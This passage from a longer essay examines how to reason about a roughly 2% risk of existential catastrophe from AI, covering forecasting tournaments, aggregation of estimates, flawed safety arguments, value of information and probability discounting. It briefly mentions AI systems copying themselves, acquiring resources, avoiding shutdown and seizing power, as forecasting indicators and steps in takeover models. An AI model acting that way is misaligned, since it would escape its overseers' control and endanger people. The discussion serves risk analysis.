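The past is hard to interpret for a related reason. Everyone who looks back sees a history in which their ancestors survived, whether the risk was 0.1% a century or 50%. Survival still seems to be some evidence of safety. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a man who faces a firing squad and finds that every marksman has missed. The man could not have observed his own death, yet he is right to suspect that they missed on purpose. Philosophers still argue about such cases, but for a single century the dispute hardly matters, because it concerns whether to multiply the odds of a 2% risk, relative to a negligible one, by 0.98 or by 1.

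Our species has lasted at least 2,000 centuries, which would be almost impossible if the natural risk of extinction were 2% a century. However, survivors would see a long history whatever the risk had been. Craters on the Moon are better evidence about asteroids, because impacts there could not have killed the people who now count them. Neither source helps with AI, which is too new to have such a history.

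When large disasters are rare, smaller ones can sometimes be used to estimate how often large ones will happen. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of asteroids in Normal Tech's 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal doubts that anyone could do the same with deaths caused by AI. There have been too few to establish a trend, and a trend would describe current systems rather than the future ones that people fear.

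Extrapolation is also hard to check. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) build on a proof that no proper scoring rule can distinguish the true distribution of an outcome, such as rainfall, from one that is wrong only at the extremes. They propose looking only at outcomes above a high threshold and checking whether they are as frequent and as severe as the forecasts implied. They tried this on European rainfall, where downpours are common enough to compare with the forecasts. There have not been enough disasters that nearly ended humanity to do the same for existential catastrophe.

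### Accuracy on questions that resolve sooner

Past long-range forecasts are little help in identifying people with a good forecasting record, whom we should perhaps trust if nobody can check a forecast of extinction. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* looked for forecasts of ten years or more and found that most were too vague to score. For example, one forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Few forecasters stated how confident they were, and few had a strong incentive to be accurate.

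The best evidence comes from the 2022 tournament in which superforecasters put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.38% and experts put it at 3%. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and four of these concerned AI's scores on tests. The table, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes.

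| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

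The forecast of about 2% on the Olympiad question could be checked, and the event happened. That alone proves little, since an event correctly forecast at 2.3% happens once in 43 times. The stronger evidence is that all four results surprised the superforecasters in the same direction. The experts had given each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. Multiplying the four ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts' view of AI progress, but that is far too high, because the same rapid improvement in language models produced all four results. The odds from a single question are a fairer guide, and even those are much stronger evidence than a century of survival.

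Other tests have found the same weakness. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by more than any other group. By the second year, machine learning researchers had corrected their forecasts, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

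Someone can be right about how fast AI will advance and still be wrong about whether it will kill everyone. The experts may simply expect technology in general to advance quickly. For example, they predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million.

The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their forecasts of the risks by 2100, including extinction. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters had no distinctive view of the risk for others to adopt. More questions will resolve in 2030. On the short-range questions resolved so far, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that always predicts no change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. That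 rule would also have given extinction a probability of zero.

### Forecasts of other people's forecasts

Another method scores forecasters against other forecasts instead of the unknown outcome. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes splitting proven forecasters into two teams and asking each to predict the other's median forecast. The organizers can score these predictions within days, even if the question is about 2100. If each team expects the other to work hard at finding the truth, its best prediction of the other's answer is its own best estimate of the truth. The rules have to stop teams from colluding or settling on an obvious number.

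Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the method has worked for questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. They doubt that it works for extinction by AI, where more effort may not make the estimates more accurate. The 2022 medians are also public now, so a team that had to guess another team's answer could start from 0.38% and barely adjust it. Agreement on that figure would then be evidence only that both teams had read the same report.

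*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the worried participants' poor guesses about everyone else's views as a reason to trust the lower estimates. But these participants misjudged other people's opinions, which aren't the source of the danger.

Karger and colleagues also suggest that forecasters practice on simulated worlds, including on probabilities below 1%. A simulation can run thousands of times, so it could supply the repeated trials that history lacks. These trials would show whether a person can recognize a 0.1% chance in a system whose rules somebody wrote, which is easier than recognizing one in the real world.

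### Indicators agreed in advance

People who disagree about the risk by 2100 may still agree on what earlier evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such evidence in April and May 2023, in an adversarial collaboration between 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The median estimate of the risk by 2100 moved only from 25% to 20% in the concerned group and from 0.10% to 0.12% among the skeptics. Many participants who changed their estimates didn't credit the arguments they had heard. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered theirs cited growing attention to AI risk from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

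The main task was to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and shift both groups' views. The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an independent evaluator then called ARC Evals, would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Averaging over the possible answers, the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

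The skeptics' numbers help explain why the effect is so small. According to Karger's interview with Rodriguez and Harris, the skeptics gave about a 1% chance that METR would reach this conclusion. If it did, their probability of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. In the other 99% of cases, then, the skeptics' probability would fall only to about 0.09%, so they expected to learn almost nothing.

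Wording was a problem here too, because a vague indicator lets both sides claim that the result supports them. One reader asked whether "avoiding being deactivated" meant renting servers from several companies, so that a spare copy could take over, or breaking into secure computing centers, which is much harder.

Much of the disagreement was about what would happen long after 2030. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass humans in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics put the chance of severe effects from AI, such as extinction or a large fall in population or well-being, at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. It is hard to think of an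 event in the next few years that would decide between those starting points. One of the most informative questions the participants found was whether their peers would change their minds.

### Are the estimates too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on these probabilities. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept. A forecaster could justify a probability with the record of similar events, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. A reliable theory, like the physics of asteroid impacts, could also justify one, but we have no such theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond. The only other basis is the forecaster's own judgment, which others have reason to trust only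 if the forecaster has a record of predicting this kind of event correctly.

They argue that such a record is impossible to establish because the usual scores barely penalize overestimating rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the better forecaster needs about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of being ahead on log score, and about a trillion on Brier score.

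These numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, and one may get an easier set. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough with either score, and only about 1,000 of those would involve probabilities below 1%. Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. If someone gives each of 299 unrelated events a 1% chance and none of them happens, we have good reason to think their forecasts are too high. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to call this kind of overestimation "empirically undetectable". But they are right about the case that concerns them, extinction by AI, because nobody has hundreds of resolved questions that resemble it.

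They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Both effects seem plausible. Their other reason is weaker. They think an unsure forecaster will report the top of their range, because the log score penalizes a forecast that was too low much more than one that was too high. But as they acknowledge in a footnote, a proper score rewards reporting the average of the range.

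Narayanan and Kapoor do not object in principle to giving unique events a probability, but they think these particular probabilities are bad. The Doom Debates episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) missed this point when it dismissed their essay as a misunderstanding of Bayesian reasoning.

A better reply is that governments can't avoid relying on some probability. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts too. They write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, but don't say by how much. They also recommend policies that suit "a range of possible estimates", but don't give the range. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, wrote that if the forecasts are so unreliable, nobody can be confident that restrictions would backfire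 either. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people at congressional hearings on AI already assume the risk is large enough to matter, usually without saying how large.

Stating risks as numbers also exposes mistakes that a word like "negligible" would hide. An example in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* unintentionally shows this. Its hypothetical skeptic puts the risk of catastrophe from AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1%, and would raise the first estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe afterward is already 1 in 100,000, ten times the skeptic's total.

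Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a probability implied by a decision still gives the government no right to impose restrictions on people who reject that probability. They place the burden of proof on whoever wants the restrictions. This rule is reasonable for ordinary disputes, but harder to defend when doing nothing also exposes people to a danger they haven't accepted.

How much the unreliability matters depends on the policy's cost. A government that can't tell whether the risk is 2% or 0.2% a century could still reasonably spend Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion on AI safety. Even at 0.2% and under their harsh assumptions, the spending would be worthwhile if it removed about a thirteenth of the decade's risk. A slowdown that cost 1% of a year's GDP would be worthwhile only at the higher figure, because at 0.2% it would have to remove more risk than the decade contains.

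## Should doubt about an estimate push it up?

Doubt can move a 2% estimate of existential catastrophe in either direction, whereas it nearly always raises a tiny estimate. Nobody can check the 2% figure, and the reasoning behind it could easily be wrong. Some people take this as a reason to worry more, because the true risk might be much higher, while others take it as a reason to worry less.

### When the argument is wrong

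Suppose a scientific report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. A reader who wants the overall chance has to allow for a flaw. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* if *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* if not *A*) × P(not *A*).

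Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is seriously flawed. If the reader also thinks the catastrophe would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening given such a flaw, the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the total risk, a thousand times the report's own figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the report was probably mistaken, because a one-in-a-billion accident is so much rarer.

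A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be too low an estimate for the report. One study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Most of those were slips in rounding or copying, which often don't change a paper's conclusion. These rates are also only a loose guide to safety reports, which may get more checking than ordinary papers.

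An argument can fail even if all the arithmetic is right. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin's mistake about the age of the Earth was more fundamental. He calculated 20 to 40 million years from the planet's temperature, before anyone knew that radioactive decay was heating it.

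### The particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their method on particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, physicists considered whether it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. The main reassurance came from cosmic rays, which have caused similar collisions on the Moon and throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the visible stars. An influential analysis used this evidence to put the risk below 2 in a billion for each year of operation.

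That analysis takes about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, there is a 0.3% chance of at least one error. If the chance of disaster given an error were even one in a million, this part of the risk would exceed the published figure.

The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in its safety argument, which didn't account for the fact that people can only look back on a past they survived. They corrected for this with a model of when planets form, and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion a year. Ord and colleagues rightly cite the episode as proof that experts can miss a serious gap in a safety argument. But the corrected limit was about 2,000 times lower than the earlier one, so this flaw had not hidden any danger.

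The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was that it might create tiny black holes. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered it with three arguments, each covering the case where the previous one fails. Several theories predict that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't evaporate, they could be dangerous only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which the same physics makes unlikely. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last, or black holes like them would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

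Giddings and Mangano gave no probability in their paper, but Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No argument can justify so small a number by itself, because the argument may be flawed. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster given a flaw is one in a billion, the risk is 10⁻¹³, which is 10²⁷ times 10⁻⁴⁰.

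Almost everyone would still accept a risk of 10⁻¹³, so it matters how likely disaster is if the safety argument fails. Ord and colleagues calculated how low that probability must be. Destroying the Earth in 2008 would have killed 6.5 billion people, so if society will accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, the total risk must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument, and wanted more analysis before anyone relied on the safety report.

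Their demand for more analysis was reasonable, but 0.15% is a more modest claim than it sounds. Finding a flaw in an argument for safety returns readers to whatever they would have believed without the argument, and doesn't itself show that there is danger. Someone who would have put the risk at one in a million gets an overall risk of 10⁻¹⁰, or less than one expected death.

Ord and colleagues argue that this way of thinking doesn't forbid every act that nobody can prove safe, such as dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of any way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, they reason, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. Physicists had, however, described ways a collider could destroy the world. Doubt can also be reduced by using more than one argument. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and are truly independent,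 the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

Their argument could be wrong too. But suppose there is a 90% chance that it is wrong, in which case readers should take the report's estimate of one in a billion at face value. The remaining 10% chance that the right estimate is one in a million still raises the overall estimate to about one in 10 million.

### Why 2% can move either way

Doubt raises a one-in-a-billion estimate because almost any other number is higher. For the same reason, it lowers an estimate close to 100%. There is plenty of room on both sides of 2%. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the reasoning behind the estimate is flawed, which isn't excessive when the wording of a question can change people's answers so much. If the risk given a flaw is 10%, the overall risk is

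0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%.

If the risk given a flaw is 0.1%, it is

0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 0.1% = 1.4%.

Whether doubt should raise or lower a 2% estimate depends on how the person reached it. One person may think advanced AI would be very dangerous but expect engineers to learn to control it. If that expectation is mistaken, the risk is above 2%. Another may have started worrying only after hearing a detailed story of how a machine could seize power. If the story is flawed, they lose most of their reason for worry, and their estimate should fall.

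If the argument or model behind a 2% estimate has a 30% chance of being flawed, the corrected estimate could be anywhere from 1.4% to 31.4%. The top of that range assumes that a flaw would make catastrophe certain, so the range alone isn't a reason to raise every 2% estimate. Some people plan as if catastrophe were certain, but that is a decision about how to act, not a correction to the estimate. The correction applies only to the result of a particular argument or model. A person's credence should already include doubts about their own reasoning, so adjusting it again counts those doubts twice.

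### A million equally confident claims

In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander made a different case against very low estimates. Some people had told him that the chance of human-level AI this century was one in a million or less. He replied that anyone entitled to that much confidence should be able to make a million predictions of similar difficulty and be wrong about once. But in experiments with trivia questions, people who said they were 99% sure were wrong about 20% of the time, and those who put their chance of error at one in a million were wrong about 5% of the time.

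He added that people who give such low numbers have usually forgotten some of the ways the event could happen. For example, if there is a 1% chance that genetic engineering will produce people far cleverer than anyone alive, and a 1% chance that those people could then build human-level AI, this route alone has a probability of 1 in 10,000.

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* uses similar reasoning to argue that there is at least a 1% chance of artificial superintelligence within five years. The chance of catastrophe also depends on how likely superintelligence is to cause one if it arrives. Someone who put that at 1% would estimate at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe from superintelligence arriving in those five years.

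Alexander accepted that one-in-a-million claims are sometimes right. Anyone can safely say that a particular stranger won't win the lottery, because it has millions of equally likely outcomes and a known way of choosing among them. The trivia questions had only two possible answers. Extinction by AI is hard to place between these cases. Unlike a lottery, it has no known odds, but a detailed story about it can be wrong in many more ways than a true-or-false answer can.

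The argument also can't apply to every imagined danger. If people described 200 ways for humanity to end this century, and each had a 1% chance, the probabilities would add up to 200%, which is impossible because humanity can end only once. Most of those stories must therefore have probabilities far below 1%, even though nobody has a good model of any of them. Someone who finds Alexander convincing could also reject one in a million and still settle on 0.01% or 0.1% rather than 2%.

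### How to combine 50% and 0.1%

Aaronson said he arrived at his own 2% by taking the geometric mean of two estimates, which is the square root of their product. His friends in the rationalist community, many of whom worry about AI, might consider about 50% sane, while his other friends might say about 0.1% if he could get them to consider the question at all. He chose the geometric mean so that both camps "would sneer at me equally". He was joking, but anyone who hears conflicting estimates has to combine them somehow, and the three usual methods give very different answers.

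| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the probabilities | √(0.5 × 0.001) | 2.2% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | √(1/1 × 1/999), or odds of about 1 to 32 | 3.1% |
| Plain average | (50% + 0.1%) / 2 | 25% |

Aaronson's method gives probabilities that don't add up to 100%. It puts the chance of catastrophe at 2.2%. Applied to the chance of no catastrophe, it gives √(0.5 × 0.999), or 71%, for a total of 73%. Its results can serve as rough summaries of opinion but not as probabilities.

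The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 50% is 1 to 1 and 0.1% is 1 to 999. Taking the geometric mean of the odds is a sensible way to combine estimates from several forecasters of similar skill who have each weighed all the evidence they know of. If new evidence doubles everyone's odds, it also doubles the combined odds. On large collections of ordinary forecasts, this method has also been more accurate than a plain average. But if a single forecaster says 0%, the combined estimate is zero, whatever everyone else thinks.

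The plain average is right when one of the estimates is correct and you don't know which. A reader of the forum essay *Dissolving AI Risk* illustrates this with a gamble that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, with equal probability. The plain average is 25%, so the gamble is worth 0.25 × $80 − 0.75 × $20, or $5. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, which implies an average loss of about $11, so someone who used it would turn down a gamble that makes money in the long run.

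An expected-value calculation therefore needs the arithmetic mean of the risks a person thinks possible, weighted by how likely each one is to be right. The weights don't have to be equal. If one of Aaronson's two groups of friends is right, an overall estimate of 2% implies about a 4% chance that it is the worried group. That may be reasonable, but he would need a reason to trust the other group about 25 times as much. The two methods can also be combined, by taking the geometric mean of the odds among forecasters who share the same basic assumptions and then a weighted average across the different sets of assumptions.

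The choice between averaging methods matters much less when the estimates are closer together. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who say 1% and 10%. The geometric mean of their odds gives 3.2%, and the plain average gives 5.5%. For the 2022 tournament's two medians for extinction by AI, 3% and 0.38%, the same two methods give 1.1% and 1.7%.

Doubt can raise a 2% estimate if 2% is the middle of a range rather than its average. Someone who says "2%, give or take a factor of ten" may mean that 0.2% and 20% are equally likely. If so, they should use the average of those, about 10%, in an expected-value calculation.

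### Estimates built from several steps

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive AI. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research that would make it so. If extremely powerful systems appear, their goals might not lead them to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any systems whose goals would. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The probability of destruction is therefore the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on.

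| Chance that each safeguard fails, if the earlier ones have failed | Chance that all four fail |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% |
| 25% | 0.4% |
| 38% | 2% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 90% | 66% |

Small disagreements about the steps produce large disagreements about the result. Doubling each chance of failure from 25% to 50% multiplies the overall risk by 16. The risk grows 6,561-fold between the first row and the last. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly call this a 6,561-fold difference in the chance of survival, which falls from 99.99% to 34%, a factor of about three.

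Cappelen and colleagues think plausible answers put the risk at 5% or more. Suppose there is a 20% chance that neither science nor a ban will stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. To keep the overall risk below 5%, a person must be more than 75% sure that one of the other two safeguards would then work. For an overall risk of 2%, they must be 90% sure. Both sides of the 2023 adversarial collaboration gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at nearly all work by 2100. If extremely powerful AI is equally likely, a 2% estimate requires almost 98% confidence in the remaining safeguards. These figures aren't quite comparable with a 2% risk this century, though, because Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years and include futures in which humans survive but can no longer make meaningful choices.

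The condition "if the earlier ones have failed" is easy to forget, but it matters because whatever defeats one safeguard may weaken the next. For instance, an AI system in conflict with humanity would also be harder to detect and disable. If the first safeguard has a 38% chance of failing, but each later one has a 60% chance once the earlier ones have failed, the overall risk is 8% rather than 2%.

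The result also depends on whether the steps are required for catastrophe or for survival. Someone who knows nothing about a subject may answer "50%" to every question. If a catastrophe requires six events, and each gets that answer, the estimate is 1.6%, so an estimate near 2% can come from ignorance alone. If the six events are instead required for humanity to survive, the same answers imply a 98% chance of catastrophe.

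By coincidence, 1.6% is also the headline figure of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which a health economist wrote for an essay contest in 2022. It uses six steps adapted from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith:

1. People have strong incentives to build and use very capable AI.
2. Systems that share human goals are much harder to build than systems that only seem to.
3. Nobody deliberately orders the AI to do something catastrophic. (The essay covers only AI that is out of control.)
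4. The AI gets the opportunity to do great damage.
5. Its power grows until it has permanently disempowered almost everyone.
6. This outcome is an existential catastrophe.

The author surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in existential risk. Multiplying the average answers for the six steps gave a risk of 18.7%, close to the 23.2% that respondents gave when asked directly. The author then created 5,000 artificial forecasts, each made by picking one survey answer at random for every step and multiplying the six together. About half were below 3%. The geometric mean of their odds was 1.6%, and the author concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

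The low numbers arise because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied, so one low answer shrinks the total and a high answer elsewhere can't raise it. For example, four steps at 60% and a fifth at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% leaves the total at 1.3%.

This is correct, but it doesn't justify using 1.6% as the risk. If each artificial forecast describes a world we might be living in, the overall risk has to be the plain average of the forecasts, which was 9.65%. One reader noticed that multiplying the plain average answers to each step gives almost the same number, 9.74%, without any simulation. Another pointed out that 7.6% of the artificial forecasts were above 35%. Those alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or 2.7%, to the overall risk, which is more than 1.6%.

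The 1.6% estimate is also fragile. The method treats the answers to different steps as unrelated, and the author admits that it fails if they are related. Keeping each person's six answers together raises the figure to 2.3%. When a reader asked about extreme answers, the author removed some answers, including the lowest tenth, and the figure rose to about 7%. Other readers objected that the estimate relies on a single model, in which catastrophe requires every step to happen. Nearly all the respondents themselves thought the risk was above 1.6%.

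The author cared less about the average forecast than about the spread of the forecasts. An average of 10% could mean that the risk is 10% in every case, or that there is a small chance of a much higher risk. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but the difference affects whether to investigate before acting.

### Finding out before deciding

One essay compares the situation to buying a house in a neighborhood known for faulty wiring. The realtor says there is a 10% chance of fire each year. Then a builder explains that an incompetent electrician wired some of the houses, which have a 50% chance of fire, while the rest have about a 1% chance. The buyer should find out who wired the house, then either replace the wiring or do nothing. Both are better than insuring the house against an average risk that it doesn't have.

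The cyclist with the $600 bicycle can put a price on such information. Suppose the 2% chance of theft comes from a 20% chance that a gang works the street. A gang would have a 10% chance of taking the bicycle this year, and without one there is no risk. A lock that would stop any theft costs $18, which is more than the expected loss of $12, so the cyclist shouldn't buy it. But if the cyclist can first find out for certain whether there is a gang, they will need the lock only 20% of the time, at an average cost of $3.60. The information is therefore worth up to $12 minus $3.60, or $8.40. If every street had the same 2% risk, the expected loss would still be $12, but finding out about gangs would be worth nothing.

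Information is worth less if it is unreliable or slow. If the cyclist's source is right only 80% of the time, whether or not there is a gang, the answer is worth $3.84. If the source is always right but takes six months to reply, the gang has a 5% chance of taking the bicycle in the meantime, and the answer is worth about $2.60.

A costly measure against existential catastrophe, such as a long slowdown in AI development, resembles the $18 lock. It may not be worth taking if the risk is 2% but would be if the risk is 10%, so research that could distinguish those cases might be very valuable. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* recommends studying whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power, because answers to that question most strongly separated the low-risk forecasts from the high-risk ones. Self-described experts also differed most from the full sample on this question, giving a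 76% chance that containment would fail, compared with 57% among all respondents. Still, research may not settle much in time, since the 2023 adversarial collaboration found no question likely to narrow the disagreement much by 2030.

A cheap precaution can be worth taking before the research is done. If the lock cost $6, the cyclist would do better to buy it now than to wait six months for a perfect answer, because waiting would cost about $7.10 on average.

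## May a small probability be rounded down to zero?

Several mathematicians and philosophers have defended treating a sufficiently small probability as zero when making a decision, but they had much smaller numbers than 2% in mind. They wanted to avoid cases in which anyone who goes by expected value has to give up something important for a chance that seems too small to take seriously. Some people reason similarly about a 2% chance of catastrophe and conclude that they can forget about it.

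### Pascal's mugging

Nick Bostrom published the best-known case in 2009, drawing on informal discussions by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. A stranger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for ten livres and promises to use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension in return. Pascal is almost certain that the stranger is lying. But if he thinks there is even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the stranger is honest, paying gains him 1,000 happy days on average, which is well worth ten livres. If Pascal thinks the chance is lower than that, the stranger can promise more days.

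Pascal can't easily escape the mugger by setting the chance that he is telling the truth at exactly zero. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence could then raise it, not even a trip with the mugger to the Seventh Dimension and back. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) retells a later version in which humanity's future is at stake. A stranger in a pub warns Pascal of a secret plot to release a disease that will make the Earth uninhabitable. The stranger says that the brewery that makes one of the pub's ales is also developing vaccines and needs another £2 for its electricity bill, so Pascal can save humanity by buying the stranger a pint.

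Bostrom has made a serious claim with the same structure. In 2013 he estimated that a future civilization could support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. He argued that even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point does as much good as saving 10²⁰ lives. His figure is too low by a factor of ten billion, since the expected gain is 10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰, or 10³⁰ lives.

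Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, quotes this passage as an example of what troubles people about expected value. He thinks most of us would say that nobody is obliged to pursue such a tiny chance of an astronomical gain when they could do a great deal of good with near certainty, though we wouldn't call it irrational to do so.

The opposing view, which philosophers call fanaticism, is that for any good outcome and any probability above zero, there is some finite outcome so much better that having that probability of it is better than having the lesser good for certain.

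### Where to draw the line

Probability discounting is the rule that sufficiently small probabilities count as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed it in the eighteenth century to solve the St. Petersburg game, a gambling puzzle. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected winnings (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, and so on forever), so the game has infinite expected value, yet few people would pay even $100 to play. If the player ignores every result with a chance below 1 in 10,000, only the first 13 remain, and the game is worth about $13.

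Defenders of discounting have proposed very different thresholds.

| Who proposed it | Threshold | Reason | How many times larger 2% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Comte de Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, which reasonable people ignore | 200 |
| The Marquis de Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | How much likelier a man of 47 is to die within a day than a man of 37 | 2,900 |
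| Bradley Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | Roughly the chance that a fair coin lands tails 50 times in a row | 40 trillion |

The philosopher Monton thinks the threshold can differ from person to person, within reason. Nicholas Smith, also a philosopher, argues that rational people may discount small probabilities but don't have to. He also lets a person set the threshold below every probability in a problem with finitely many outcomes, so the rule might have no effect outside games like St. Petersburg.

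None of these versions dismisses a 2% risk. Buffon's doesn't even dismiss the 0.03% that superforecasters gave for extinction by AI by 2050. Treating 2% as zero requires a higher threshold than any defender of the rule has proposed, and it would have strange results in ordinary life. With that threshold, the cyclist with a 2% chance of losing a $600 bicycle should refuse to pay a dollar for a lock, and anyone should accept a small fee to play Russian roulette with one bullet in fifty chambers.

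### One person's effect on the risk

Even if the risk is 2%, one person may be able to reduce it by only one in a million. Counting only people alive today, that reduction would save 8,200 lives in expectation. Buffon and Condorcet would both ignore a chance that small.

Whether the rule removes the 8,200 expected lives from the calculation depends on which probabilities a person rounds. Someone who rounds the probabilities of outcomes compares a 2% chance of extinction with a 1.9999% chance. Both are above every proposed threshold, so the difference counts in full. It disappears only if the person rounds the probability that their own action will be decisive.

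In an example from Kosonen, Shivani has $10,000 to give away. She can buy bed nets to prevent malaria, which would save 2.5 lives, or support research on AI safety. Kosonen assumes, conservatively, that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century and that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of that risk. Shivani's $10,000 would then lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion. Either AI causes a catastrophe whatever she does, or it causes none whatever she does, or her gift prevents one. If she rounds the probability of that last case down to zero, she should treat the research gift as achieving nothing and buy the nets.

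If the risk is 2% instead of 0.1%, the same assumptions give Shivani a 1 in 500 million chance of making the difference. That is still thousands of times smaller than Condorcet's threshold, so the rule rounds it down to zero. Without rounding, the chance is worth about 16 lives among people alive today, more than six times what the nets would save. The rule can therefore reverse a donor's decision even if she doesn't count future generations.

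Under Monton's threshold, the gift to AI safety would count, and so would a gift to pandemic prevention, which Kosonen estimates has a 1 in 50 trillion chance of making the difference. A gift to look for dangerous asteroids would not count, because its chance is only 1 in 33,000 trillion.

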